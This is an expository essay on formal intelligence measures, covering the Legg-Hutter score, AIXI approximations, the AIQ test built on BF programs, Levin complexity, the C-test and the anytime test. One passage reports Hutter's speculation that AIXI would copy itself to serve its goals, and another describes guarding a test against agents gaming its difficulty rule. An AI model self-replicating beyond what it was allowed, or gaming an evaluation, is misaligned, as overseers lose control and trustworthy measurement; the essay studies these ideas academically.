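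Even if approximations to AIXI improved smoothly with more computing power, they wouldn't give us a way to estimate Υ for an existing agent, such as a language model or a person. An algorithm that approximates AIXI takes a computing budget and produces an agent of its own. Similarly, a chess program that searches the whole game tree would play perfectly if it had enough time, but this doesn't tell us how good any other player is. A series of ideal agents may approach AIXI without including any system that a company has built. Genewein and colleagues themselves say that Universal AI theory is arguably not the main driver of modern AI.

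In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter looks for a time-limited version of AIXI that is at least as intelligent as any other program with a similar limit, and he remarks that this requires "an order relation for intelligence". Judging what the approximation has achieved therefore requires a way to compare agents, which the approximation itself doesn't supply.

Another observation in the 2026 report also makes a smooth rise less likely. A program shorter than a string's Kolmogorov complexity can reproduce the string only with errors, and Genewein and colleagues point out that there is no general way to predict how large the errors will be at each length without running the programs. For example, a million bits that look like coin tosses might come from a 300-bit program. A predictor does hardly better than guessing until it finds the program, and then it makes no mistakes. Such jumps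 need not average out when Υ adds up all environments, because the simplest environments carry so much weight that a single discovery can move the total noticeably, as in the table.

### Keeping to tasks of human interest

Genewein and colleagues anticipate the objection that "all computable tasks" is too broad a class for measuring intelligence. As a fallback, they propose either counting only tasks of current and future human interest or giving other tasks less weight.

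Dropping them would make the score much easier to estimate, because a tester could list the tasks, choose weights and run the system. But it would also give up most of the theory, and Genewein and colleagues admit that it would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. AIXI has to allow for every computable environment, so an agent designed for the listed tasks could skip much of the learning and outperform it. AIXI would then no longer be the end of the continuum. Nobody today can list the tasks that people will care about in fifty years, and if the list changes as interests change, so does the meaning of "intelligence".

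The softer version keeps every task but uses a reference machine on which the interesting ones have short programs. AIXI for that machine still scores highest. For example, suppose the machine reads a 1 followed by a 20-bit number as the task with that number on the list of a million, and reads a program starting with 0 as an ordinary program. Every task on the list then has a 21-bit description, and their combined weight is about 0.48, up from almost nothing.

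This works only because the machine contains the list, which takes about a billion bits if each task takes 1,000 bits and the tasks have nothing in common. Changing the reference machine still changes complexities by at most a constant, but that constant can be enormous. Nearly half of the score on this machine is in effect a benchmark score, and a designer with a different list could reverse the ranking of the same two systems. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice. They suggest collecting as much data as possible from "interesting sources" and training a predictor on it, but then whoever selects the sources makes the choice.

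### Hutter's use of the measure in 2012

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, used Υ much more cautiously. To examine what it would mean for intelligence to grow explosively, he separated real intelligence, or what we would intuitively regard as intelligence, from numerical intelligence, such as an IQ score.

Υ has a maximum, which at face value rules out an explosion. Hutter tests this with chess. If 1 stands for perfect play and the best program at time t has intelligence t, the programs reach 1 at time 1 without an explosion. But if we measure the same programs by 1/(1 − I), where I is their intelligence on the first scale, a program at 0.9 scores 10, one at 0.999 scores 1,000, and the score goes to infinity as t approaches 1. Both scales rank the programs in the same order. Hutter finds the first scale more plausible, but he also says that in a society of agents close to AIXI,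 a tiny advantage in Υ might decide which of them survive.

The claim that AGI and ASI differ "significantly" in Υ depends on the size of the gap between them, which rescaling can change even though it preserves their order. Υ has a natural unit, expected reward, but there is no rule for converting a difference of 0.001 into a difference in what two systems could do to the world.

Hutter also distinguishes speed from intelligence. If an agent and its environment both run a thousand times faster, nothing changes for the agent. He asks whether, of two algorithms with identical behaviour, the faster one is more intelligent. Legg and Hutter's formula gives them the same score, because the environment waits for each action. This is awkward for one of the best arguments in the 2026 report, that millions of human-level AGIs running at great speed would surely amount to an ASI. Running faster raises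 the agents' Υ score only if they use the extra time to choose better actions, and a million copies that always agree score the same as one. A group that pools its members' ideas is a new agent and may score higher, but Genewein and colleagues consider the size of that gain an open question.

Hutter doesn't claim to know where humans stand on the Υ scale. We might be so far down that a rise to the top would look like an explosion to us, or we might already be close to the top. He says he cannot rule out that we are close, but he doubts it, because humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs than worms, and he sees no good argument that the series stops near us. This reasoning doesn't use Υ. *AGI Safety Literature Review (2018)* cites him in support of an objection to the singularity, that it is unclear how to measure the intelligence that is supposed to grow.

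He does find one constructive use for the theory. If competition pushes artificial agents towards AIXI, researchers can study AIXI to learn how a society of them might behave. For instance, he thinks AIXI would probably copy itself if it believed that copies would serve its goals. Such arguments need the definition and an assumption about competition, but they don't require any measurement.

### What a non-literal measure can support

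Genewein and colleagues compare AIXI theory with thermodynamics, which doesn't tell engineers directly how to build a modern engine. This is a fair defence of studying the limit. Thermodynamics shows that an engine running between 600 and 300 kelvin has an efficiency of at most 50 per cent, and an engineer can measure a real engine's efficiency and find that it is 35 per cent. For Υ, we have no measurement of a real agent to compare with the limit.

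"From AGI to ASI" says the score gives "formal grounding" to the question of what happens as we assess intelligence on larger and larger classes of tasks. On this reading, Υ is the value that test scores would approach if testers kept adding tasks and used the right weights. The idea is coherent, but it doesn't determine which of two systems scores higher on any test that somebody has run, because the lead can change each time the class grows.

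Genewein and colleagues define progress even more loosely, as improvement on the hypothetical Legg-Hutter score "or another very broad set of tasks". A system could improve at law, medicine and programming while its Legg-Hutter score fell, which would be progress by one half of the definition and decline by the other.

This has little effect on the report's main conclusions, which are that AI is unlikely to stop exactly at human level and that nobody can easily dismiss the possibility of ASI within a decade or two. Neither conclusion depends on Υ. But anyone using the report to answer Müller and Cannon needs one meaning of "intelligence" for both premises, and a non-literal Υ doesn't provide it. The evidence is about performance on tasks that people care about, while the formal results are about Υ, and the report doesn't show that the two rank real systems in the same order.

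Genewein and colleagues doubt that we would recognise an ASI if we gave it only mundane tasks. No benchmark yet measures general ability above the human level, and a contest against thousands of experts over ten years would be far too slow. They call this difficulty the Evaluation Problem and suggest several approaches, including competitive games between AI systems, tests that AI systems design to tell agents apart, and general compression tests based on the same theory as AIXI.

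## The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Legg tried to estimate the universal intelligence of actual programs fifteen years before he co-wrote the 2026 report. According to Bayesian Investor's *quantifying artificial intelligence* (2010), he told the 2010 Singularity Summit about an automatic test that could run an AI program in more than a thousand environments. He left open what counted as a possible environment, and said that specifying it would take a 50-page paper. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) specified it in far fewer pages.

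They named the score the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. Like a modern IQ score, it isn't a quotient, but they expected readers to recognise the name as a measure of intelligence. Pereyda and Holder (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)*, use the same initials for a different measure.

### How a random program becomes an environment

The test samples environments at random, so it needs a reference machine whose programs are easy to generate. Legg and Veness chose BF, Urban Müller's eight-symbol programming language. A BF program works on a row of cells that hold small whole numbers. It can move one cell left (`<`) or right (`>`), add or subtract 1 (`+` and `-`), read a number from the input (`,`), write the number in the current cell to the output (`.`), and repeat the code between square brackets until the current cell is zero. Legg and Veness added a symbol,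 `%`, that puts a random number in the current cell, so environments can involve chance.

In the default setting, each cell holds a number from 0 to 4, and adding 1 to 4 gives 0. The agent's five possible actions are also numbered 0 to 4. In each cycle, the test runs the program with the agent's latest action and its earlier ones as input. The program's first output is the reward, which the test rescales to between −100 and +100, and its second is the observation. For example, the program `,..` reads an action and writes it twice, so an agent that chooses 4 receives +100 and observes a 4, while one that chooses 0 receives −100.

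An extra bit at the start of each program determines whether the test reverses the sign of every reward. Both settings are equally likely, so an agent that acts at random or otherwise ignores its rewards scores zero on average, because it behaves the same way in both versions and its gains in one cancel its losses in the other. This rules out an extreme case that Leike and Hutter constructed, in which an agent that always presses the same button scores close to the maximum.

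No general method can identify the programs that run forever, so Legg and Veness discard any program that needs more than 1,000 steps in a single cycle, whether it is slow or would never stop. The test ends a cycle if a program tries to write more numbers than the reward and observation require, which stops many programs that would otherwise keep running. About 90 per cent of programs finish every cycle within the limit. The test also deletes instructions that cancel out, such as `+-`, and discards programs that lack an instruction to read or an instruction to write.

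The 2007 definition caps the total reward in an environment at 1, but there is no practical way to know whether a given program will stay within the cap. AIQ instead limits the reward in each cycle and ends the episode after a fixed number of cycles. Legg and Veness considered discounting later rewards, as Leike's version of Υ does, but this would give the least weight to the later cycles, by which point an agent has usually learnt the most.

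### What the average estimates

To draw a program, the test generates bits at random until they form a complete program. Each additional bit halves the chance of drawing a particular program, just as it halves an environment's weight in Υ. The test then runs the agent once in each of N sampled programs and averages the results:

AIQ(π) ≈ (1/N) · Σ V̂(π, pᵢ)

Here V̂ is the reward that agent π earned in its episode with program pᵢ. Legg and Veness describe V̂ as a total, but the scores they report only make sense as an average per cycle. The formula has no weights because a program's length already determines how often it appears. Multiplying each result by 2^(−length) would count the length twice.

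The test doesn't need the complexity of each environment, because random sampling already draws the environments with more weight more often. In the same way, a pollster who picks a town's residents at random can estimate their average height without knowing how many people live in each street, since crowded streets supply more of the sample. The length of a sampled program doesn't establish the complexity of its environment, because a shorter program might produce the same one. Finding complexities directly takes a great deal of computation even for small programs. According to Legg and Veness, an earlier test, the C-test, had to run over two trillion programs to establish the complexity of one program with 15 symbols.

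As N grows, the average approaches

Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) · V(π, p) / Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where both sums run over the programs p that pass the checks, ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits, and V(π, p) is the agent's expected reward per cycle in an episode of the chosen length. This differs from Υ in more than the episode length. Υ weights an environment by its shortest program alone, but in AIQ every program for an environment adds to its weight. The program `,+++++..`, for example, adds 1 five times, which brings any number from 0 to 4 back to itself, so it creates the same environment as `,..`. The shortest program still contributes more than any other single program, but an environment that people could write in many ways gains weight relative to the rest.

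This new quantity is computable for any computable agent. A program could go through all BF programs in order of length, run each for the permitted number of steps, and stop when the remaining programs had too little weight to matter. Sampling gives nearly the same number much faster. Legg and Veness made the measure computable by dropping the requirement to find the shortest program and by discarding slow programs, and both changes altered what the number means.

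Each AIQ test result lies between −100 and +100, so standard statistical methods can estimate how far the average is likely to be from its expected value. The lower bounds on Υ come with no such estimate. However, the error bars on an AIQ score measure only sampling error, not the difference between AIQ and Υ.

### One estimate by hand

Suppose the test draws four programs and runs a simple agent in each for 1,000 cycles. The agent tries actions 0 to 4 for 20 cycles each, then repeats whichever earned the most for the remaining 900. The latest action comes first on each program's input. The test runs each program twice, once with the normal rewards and once with their signs reversed. The agent and the programs are invented, and the results for the program with random rewards are made up to look typical.

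| Program | Normal reward | Normal | Reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `,..` | Higher for higher-numbered actions | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| `,%..` | Random, because `%` overwrites the action | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| `>..<,` | Always −100 | −100 | 100 | 0 |
| `,>,[-<->]<..` | Highest for choosing the action one below the previous one | −99.7 | 99.8 | 0 |

In the first environment, the agent earns −100, −50, 0, 50 and 100 per cycle in the five trial periods, and these rewards cancel out. It then earns 100 in each of the remaining 900 cycles, for an average of 90 over all cycles. In the last environment, repeating an action earns −100 with normal rewards and +100 with reversed ones, so an agent that settles on a single action gains nothing overall.

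The estimated AIQ is (90 − 1 + 0 + 0) / 4, or about 22. Its standard error, which is how much the estimate typically varies between samples, is about 23, so four programs give almost no information about the true value. With 10,000 programs whose results varied as much as these, the standard error would fall to about 0.45.

An agent that also learnt to take account of its previous action could do well in the last environment by stepping down through the numbers in one version and standing still in the other. If it averaged 95 there and matched the simple agent on every other program in the sample, its score would be 46.

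### Getting more from each run

Simulating an agent for 100,000 cycles takes time, so Legg and Veness used several standard techniques to reduce the number of runs. One of these, called antithetic variates, was to run each program with both signs. This removes the large random swings that an environment such as `>..<,` would otherwise cause. The gain was very large for the random agent but typically less than a factor of 1.5 for the others.

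Stratified sampling helped more, by a factor of about four. The test groups programs by their length and the patterns of symbols they contain, and uses most of its runs on groups that are common and have widely varying results. Suppose 40 per cent of programs are in a group whose results have a standard deviation of 10, and 60 per cent are in one with a standard deviation of 50. The best split of runs is in the ratio 0.4 × 10 to 0.6 × 50, so the first group gets only about 12 per cent. The test then weights each group's average result by its original share, 40 or 60 per cent, so the uneven sampling doesn't bias the score. When Legg and Veness tested one of their agents this way, the share of runs with programs of ten symbols or fewer dropped from almost 40 per cent to 20.

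To compare two agents, Legg and Veness ran both on the same programs, a technique called common random numbers. Otherwise one agent might score higher only because it was tested in easier environments.

### The results of 2011

Legg and Veness tested six agents.

- Random is the random agent from the 2007 ranking.
- Freq usually takes the action with the best average reward so far, ignores its observations, and sometimes experiments.
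- Q(0) is basic Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation.
- Q(λ) also gives earlier actions some of the credit for a reward.
- HLQ(λ) is a version of Q(λ) that adjusts its own learning rate.
- MC-AIXI approximates AIXI.

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness et al., 2011) presented MC-AIXI as the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI. AIXI would consider every computable environment and evaluate all possible futures. MC-AIXI instead predicts from patterns in a limited stretch of its recent history and simulates a sample of possible futures.

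Every agent except MC-AIXI ran on 10,000 sampled programs at each of several episode lengths. MC-AIXI needed too much computation to run on that many. Legg and Veness tried many settings of each learning agent and reported the best. The random agent scored zero, as intended. The version of the paper published two years later (Legg and Veness 2013) plots the scores of the five learning agents on an axis from 35 to 60, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. In episodes of 100,000 cycles, the order from lowest to highest was Freq, Q(0), Q(λ), HLQ(λ) and MC-AIXI. All the scores were lower in shorter episodes because the agents had less time to learn. The other four agents kept the same order, but MC-AIXI lost its lead, and attempts to make it do as well in short episodes failed.

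These results give some experimental support, limited to BF, to the 2007 ranking of simple agents, which Legg and Hutter had defended only with examples. Legg and Veness also cite as evidence for the test that the agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher, but this shows only that AIQ agrees with what its designers already thought about six algorithms. They acknowledge that no experiment can show a test of intelligence to be correct.

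MC-AIXI has two settings that let an experimenter give it more computing power. In episodes of 50,000 cycles, simulating more futures before each action consistently raised its score. Increasing its context depth, the length of history it uses, seemed to stop helping at a depth of 8, although the error bars were too wide to be sure. Legg and Veness suggested that greater depth might help in longer episodes.

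### Reproductions and later agents

Ondřej Vadinský of the University of Economics in Prague repeated the experiments on newly generated programs. The table gives his best score for each agent minus the 2011 score, from the slides of Vadinský (2016), *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*.

| Agent | 1,000 cycles | 10,000 cycles | 100,000 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freq | −0.1 ± 0.6 | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
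| Q(0) | 0.0 ± 0.6 | −1.2 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
| Q(λ) | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −0.9 ± 0.7 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
| HLQ(λ) | −0.5 ± 0.6 | −0.9 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
| MC-AIXI | 3.5 ± 1.8 | −0.1 ± 1.9 | −4.3 ± 1.8 |

The four simpler agents scored within about a point of their original results. At 100,000 cycles they all scored about one point lower, which could happen if the new programs were slightly harder. MC-AIXI's scores differed more, and Vadinský did not know which settings Legg and Veness had used for it. Ranking the agents by their highest scores gave the same order as in 2011.

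Vadinský ran MC-AIXI with 840 combinations of settings. In episodes of 100,000 cycles, the combinations averaged 47.5, but some groups averaged only 27 and others 52. Agents that looked only one step ahead averaged about 40, and those that looked further averaged about 49. Among the better combinations, a context depth of 8 averaged 51.9, while depths of 16 and 32 averaged 50.0, so the longer episodes didn't bring the improvement that Legg and Veness had thought possible. Changing MC-AIXI's settings affected scores more than replacing it with a different algorithm.

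Legg and Veness reported in 2011 that results were qualitatively the same when cells could hold 2, 10 or 20 possible numbers instead of 5, but Vadinský found that the order of the agents changed. Scores fell as the number of actions rose for every agent except Freq, and MC-AIXI's score fell most. He suggests that he may have tuned the agents too closely to the five-number version. Giving the agents more observations made little difference. In *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, Vadinský (2018) concluded that the test seems reliable but is sensitive to its settings and may be too simple to separate agents well. In a review published the same year, *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems*, he nevertheless judged it the most suitable practical test then available.

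Later work extended the test to deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns which actions to take. Vadinský and Zeman (2024), in *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, compared two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, vanilla policy gradient and proximal policy optimisation, with Q-learning. In short episodes, the neural agents started lower, and proximal policy optimisation learnt faster than vanilla policy gradient. Given enough training, all three algorithms reached similar maximum scores. They may be equally capable, or the sampled environments may leave nothing more for them to learn.

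Running the test on a language model would be much more demanding. The 2011 sample size of 10,000 episodes of 100,000 cycles requires a billion actions, and the model would have to generate text for each one. The tester would also have to choose how to present the numbers to the model and how much of the history to show it, and different choices would define different agents. Researchers have tested frontier language models with another measure from the same body of theory, which Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues introduce in *SuperARC*.

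### What the test leaves out

Some of the programs that AIQ discards for running too long would eventually have finished, and others never would. Υ also excludes the programs that never finish, but it includes the slow ones. If all the discarded programs were merely slow, they would make up about a tenth of the total weight. An agent that scored 50 on the rest could have a true average anywhere from 35 to 55, a far wider range than the error bars. Legg and Veness raised the limit of 1,000 steps and saw no measurable change, which suggests that most of the discarded programs never finish. It could also mean that the agents they tested were too weak to benefit from slower environments, as a more capable agent might.

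AIQ also uses a fixed reference machine, BF, whereas the definition of Υ leaves the choice open. Legg and Veness are somewhat encouraged that BF, the only machine they tried, gave sensible results, though they call this one data point. Their variations, such as writing the observation before the reward, all kept BF's basic instructions. Vadinský found that even changing the size of the numbers could change the agents' ranking.

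The environments are also small. Many programs have 20 symbols or more, and Legg and Veness could make little sense of many that were about 30 symbols long. But a short program can be hard to read and still produce a simple environment. Vadinský's examples of trivial programs include those whose rewards depend only on chance and those that provide no observations. If BF's ten symbols, counting `%` and the one that marks the end of a program, were equally likely, a random program would reach 200 symbols about once in 1.4 billion draws. Even 200 symbols are far too few for the rules of chess, so a sample of 10,000 programs will almost certainly contain nothing as complicated as chess.

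This neglect of complicated environments mostly matches Υ, which also gives them very little weight. Drawing more programs would make the AIQ score more precise without giving such environments more influence. Legg and Veness discuss building three-dimensional space and elementary physics into the reference machine, which would bring the environments closer to real life. They chose a simple machine for their first tests because a complex one is much harder to develop.

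The fixed episode length can also change which agent counts as more intelligent. In the 2011 tests, MC-AIXI had the highest AIQ of the six agents in episodes of 100,000 cycles but not in shorter ones, so it was more intelligent than HLQ(λ) at one length and not at another. The 2007 definition has no episode length to set. Anyone who replaces "intelligence" with AIQ in an argument has to choose an episode length, a range of numbers and a step limit, and keep them the same in every premise.

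## The C-test and the anytime test

Legg and Veness do not need to compute the complexity of an environment, because random sampling weights the environments. Researchers in Valencia and Melbourne instead replaced Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure, which they used to grade each problem.

### Levin complexity

The measure is Levin complexity (Kt), named after the computer scientist Leonid Levin. K counts only a program's length, but Kt also counts its running time:

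Kt(x) = min [ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p)]

Here p ranges over all programs that print x, ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits, and t(p) is the number of steps it takes. Doubling the running time adds 1 to the total, as does lengthening the program by one bit. A 10-bit program that takes 1,024 steps has the same total, 20, as an 18-bit program that takes 4. Steps are counted on the reference machine, so a faster computer doesn't change Kt.

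Kt is computable because counting time limits how long we need to run each program. Suppose a 20-bit program contains x and prints it in 16 steps, for a total of 20 + log₂ 16 = 24. A 10-bit program can have a lower total only if it finishes in fewer than 2^14 steps, and a program of 24 bits or more can't have one. We can run each program shorter than 24 bits up to its limit, abandon those that haven't printed x, and take the lowest total. It doesn't matter whether the abandoned programs would ever stop. If the 10-bit program printed x after a trillion steps, K(x) would be at most 10, but the program's total for Kt would be about 50, so the 20-bit program's total would still be lower.

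The limits in this example add up to at most 2^24 steps, or about 17 million. Each extra bit in the starting total doubles the work, so a string with a starting total of 100 could take about 10^30 steps. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) warn in *Measuring universal intelligence* that Kt, though computable, is not efficient to compute.

The proof that K is uncomputable doesn't carry over to Kt. The searcher of about 1,000,043 bits from that proof can find a string whose Kt, rather than K, exceeds two million without contradiction, as long as it runs for more than 2^999,957 steps. That string has a K of at most 1,000,043 and a Kt above two million. A larger target can make the gap between K and Kt as wide as we like.

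Kt also needs an extra assumption to stay roughly independent of the reference machine. K changes by at most a constant because one machine can simulate another, but for Kt the simulation must also be fast. If the simulator is 50 bits long and takes at most 8 steps for each step of the old machine, Kt rises by at most 53. But if a program that took t steps now takes t², the logarithm of its running time doubles. For a program that ran for 2^40 steps, this adds 40 bits to the 50, and slower programs add more. Kt is therefore guaranteed to change by at most a constant only between machines that simulate each other in linear time, which means slowing programs down by at most a fixed factor. Not all universal machines do this. A one-tape Turing machine can need about n² steps for a job that a two-tape machine does in about n.

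### The C-test

José Hernández-Orallo, of the Universitat Politècnica de València, introduced the C-test in 1998 with N. Minaya-Collado. They defined intelligence as the ability to comprehend, by which they meant finding the dominant pattern in some evidence. The test looks like part of an IQ test: the person sees a series of letters and has to continue it. Two of the series that Hernández-Orallo and Dowe reprint are these:

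| Complexity (Kt) | Series | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j | m |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x | g |

The easier series moves three letters forward each time. The harder one interleaves two series, one that runs backwards through the alphabet (a, z, y, x) and one that skips every other letter (a, c, e, g).

The designers generated the series by computer and graded them by Kt, using a simple theoretical computer called an accumulator machine as the reference machine. This sets a question's difficulty before anyone tries to answer it, whereas designers of adaptive IQ tests usually estimate difficulty from how earlier candidates did, which ties the grades to a particular population.

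Every finite series has many possible continuations, as the polynomial that continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 58 showed. The designers called a pattern projectible if it explains every symbol in the series without exceptions, and they used only series whose simplest projectible pattern had no rival of similar complexity. If the simplest pattern took 9 bits and its rival 10, Occam's razor would favour the simplest by only two to one, and a different reference machine could reverse their order. If the rival took 20 bits, the odds would be about two thousand to one. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say that this restriction reduces the ambiguity and the dependence on the machine but doesn't remove either.

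The designers gave the test to people who also took a conventional IQ test, and the two sets of scores correlated highly. The 2010 account gives neither the number of people nor the size of the correlation, so it's hard to know how strong this evidence is. If the correlation holds up, questions that a computer generated and graded from a formal definition measure much the same thing as questions psychologists refined over decades.

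That resemblance turned out to be a weakness. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe showed that a fairly simple program could score reasonably well on several IQ tests. Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues inferred that such programs could do well on C-tests too, and stopped regarding the C-test as a measure of intelligence as a whole. The C-test also requires only prediction, so a candidate never has to plan, or to act in order to learn something. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe it as a static precursor of Υ, in which the environment shows several observations and gives no rewards.

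### Choosing environments that can tell agents apart

The 2010 test uses interactive environments like those in Υ. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted it to work for a person, an ape or a program, however fast or slow. They call it an anytime test because the tester can stop at any moment and still have an estimate, which should improve with more time.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe argue that sampling environments by their weights in Υ, as Legg and Hutter suggest, would waste most of the test. If the simplest environment has a complexity of one bit, they estimate that the 16 or so environments with a complexity of 4 or less carry about 95 per cent of the weight. The figure can't be exact, since 16 environments with a weight of at least a sixteenth each would account for all of it. But on such a reference machine, a few trivial environments would largely determine the score. They also doubt that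 an agent that solves every environment below 20 bits of complexity and none above is more intelligent than one that does reasonably well in all of them.

Choosing environments with a high K doesn't guarantee difficulty either. Suppose an environment has two actions and behaves intricately only after one particular sequence of ten actions, and trivially otherwise. Its K is high, but an agent that acts at random will miss the intricate part 1,023 times out of 1,024.

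Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore restrict the environments in two ways. First, an environment must be reward-sensitive, which means that at every point the agent has at least two ways to continue that earn different total rewards within a set number of actions. The agent may make a mistake it can't undo, as long as its later choices still affect its rewards. This rules out environments that always give the same reward, and also draughts with ordinary scoring, because a player can reach a position where every move loses. They suggest repairing such games by giving a better score for losing in 45 moves than for losing in 25.

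An environment must also be balanced, meaning that rewards range from −1 to 1 and an agent that acts at random earns 0 on average. In one example, a robot has three buttons, one for each of three cells. A white ball and a black ball appear in two of the cells, in one of four arrangements chosen at random. Pressing the button for the white ball's cell earns 1, the black ball's cell earns −1, and the empty cell earns 0. The white ball is in the first cell half the time and the black ball never is, so a robot that always presses the first button averages 1/2. Always pressing either of the other buttons averages −1/4. A random robot averages 0, and one that always presses the white ball's button earns 1 every time. The AIQ test achieves balance only across pairs of environments, whereas here every environment must be balanced.

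Kt doesn't directly apply to an environment, because an environment never finishes running. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe instead add the program's length to the logarithm of its slowest response time in the first n cycles, whatever actions the agent takes. They call the sum Ktmax, and credit both Kt and the speed prior, which also penalises slow programs. An environment with a 20-bit program and a slowest response of 1,024 steps has a Ktmax of 30. Without the limit n, an environment that checked at cycle i whether i was prime would have an infinite Ktmax, because the checks would take longer and longer.

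The limit makes Ktmax computable, as long as two programs that agree for n cycles count as the same environment. Computing it directly with five actions and 20 cycles would require checking about 95 trillion sequences of actions for a slow response.

### Adapting to the agent

The test starts at complexity level 1 with a time slot of about a microsecond. It then repeats these steps:

1. Pick an environment that the agent hasn't met, with a complexity at or just below the current level. If none is left, raise the level by 1.
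2. Let the agent interact with it until the slot ends, and record its average reward r.
3. Change the level by the fraction r/2. At level 10, a reward of 0.5 raises it to 12.5, and a reward of −0.5 lowers it to 7.5.
4. Make the next slot half as long again.

Whenever the tester stops, the score is the average of r over all the environments used.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe chose the rule for changing the level to prevent a form of cheating. If every failure lowered the level by the same amount, an agent could do very well in an easy environment, fail narrowly in the next, and return to the easy ones. With their rule, dropping many levels requires large negative rewards, which lower the score. They also guard against an agent that acts quickly at random until it gets lucky and then stops. If it makes ten moves in the first half of a slot and none in the second, only the first five count toward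 the score.

The short early slots are meant to accommodate fast machines, but they put slow agents at a severe disadvantage. A person who takes four seconds over each action, for example, would score zero in the first 38 rounds because the slots are too short. A 20-minute test has time for 49 complete rounds. If the person averaged 0.9 in the last 11, the final score would be about 0.2, while a program fast enough to average 0.9 from the start would score 0.9. Speed matters less in longer tests, as Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect, but the slots lengthen so quickly that even after a year of testing the person would reach only about 0.44.

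They also define a version that ignores speed by counting interactions instead of time, and they recommend using the two together. An agent that does badly on the timed version and well on the untimed one is slow but intelligent. If two algorithms behave identically, the timed test can give the faster one a higher score, while the untimed test, like Υ, scores them equally.

The level can also rise faster than anyone can grade environments by complexity. An agent that averaged 0.2 for 50 rounds would reach a level of about 117, and an exhaustive search for a Ktmax that high could take more than 10^35 steps. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe allow a tester to substitute any other computable measure of complexity, and their group did so in a prototype.

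### People against Q-learning

The anYnt project, which built the prototype, ran from September 2009 to December 2011, according to its *Anytime Universal Intelligence* page. The prototype's environments are small networks of cells. Two objects called Good and Evil move between the cells by repeating a fixed sequence of actions. The agent earns a positive reward for being in the same cell as Good and a negative one for being in the same cell as Evil. The environments are balanced because Good and Evil follow the same sequence from random starting cells.

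The prototype was much simpler than the 2010 design. It didn't adapt to the agent or account for speed, and the researchers estimated complexity by compressing descriptions of the environments with an ordinary file compressor instead of calculating Kt.

*Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2011) first compared four programs over 10,000 steps. One acted at random, one moved to Good's cell whenever Good was next to it, and an "oracle" could see where Good would go next. The fourth was Q-learning, the standard algorithm that Legg and Veness also tested. In an example with eight cells, the random program averaged 0, the follower nearly 0.5, Q-learning about 0.63 and the oracle about 0.83. Across several hundred environments, only Q-learning's score fell clearly as the estimated complexity rose. This is some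 evidence that grading environments by complexity works, since only Q-learning had to learn the pattern.

In the main experiment of *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave the same test to 20 people and to Q-learning. The people were PhD students, researchers and teaching staff from a university department, aged 20 to 50. Each test had seven environments, with three to nine cells and 20 to 80 steps each, making 350 steps in total. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues allowed about four seconds per step so that the test would take around 20 minutes.

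People saw coloured squares and moved by choosing one of the accessible ones. Neutral symbols stood for Good and Evil, so participants had to work out from the rewards which was which. Q-learning received the same information as data. The researchers had chosen its two main settings by testing 400 combinations on environments of the same general kind, each for 1,000 sessions of 10,000 steps, or four billion steps in all.

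| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation of reward with estimated complexity | −0.257 | −0.444 |

The difference in mean reward between the people and Q-learning was not statistically significant (P = 0.506). The reported test statistic implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.09 in Q-learning's favour to about 0.05 in the people's favour. With 20 people, the result doesn't show that the two are equal, but it does rule out a large human lead in these environments. Both did worse as complexity rose, and the number of cells made no significant difference.

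Insa-Cabrera and colleagues say that they don't consider Q-learning very intelligent, so the scores don't represent the real difference between it and a university researcher. They conclude that the tests are probably not general enough. A test that works for people, or for machines, may not place both on one scale.

They offer several explanations. Q-learning's settings were tuned for these environments, and the researchers reset it between exercises, which they couldn't do with people. The patterns may have been too simple, although people found some of the later ones very difficult, and the researchers doubt that longer and harder exercises would necessarily help people. *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2012) adds that the environments were small enough for Q-learning to store what it learnt about each situation. It also notes that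 people couldn't reuse what they had learnt in earlier exercises, which they are supposed to be good at, and that Good and Evil never reacted to them.

The 2011 comparison attributes the problem mostly to the distribution of environments. When simple environments are the most likely, rich interaction almost never occurs, and social skills and accumulated knowledge count for little. The researchers proposed a new distribution, called Darwin-Wallace, to make the environments more realistic.

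This reasoning depends on knowing the right answer in advance. Legg and Veness trusted their test partly because its results matched their expectations, and the anYnt researchers rejected their prototype's result because it did not match theirs. Legg and Hutter had doubts about how high people would score, so a tie between people and Q-learning might be roughly correct as a measure of Υ and still be a poor guide to intelligence in the ordinary sense. The prototype can't settle this because it sampled only one small family of environments. In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wrote that tests like theirs would be needed to determine when a machine as intelligent as its makers has arrived.

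### Whether Kt approximates Υ

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe call Kt a computable approximation to K. Kt is never lower than K, so it is an upper bound. With more computing power, the method that approximates K from above gives bounds closer to K, but Kt stays the same. A search for Kt stops at a definite number, which may be far above K, as it is for the string that the searcher prints.

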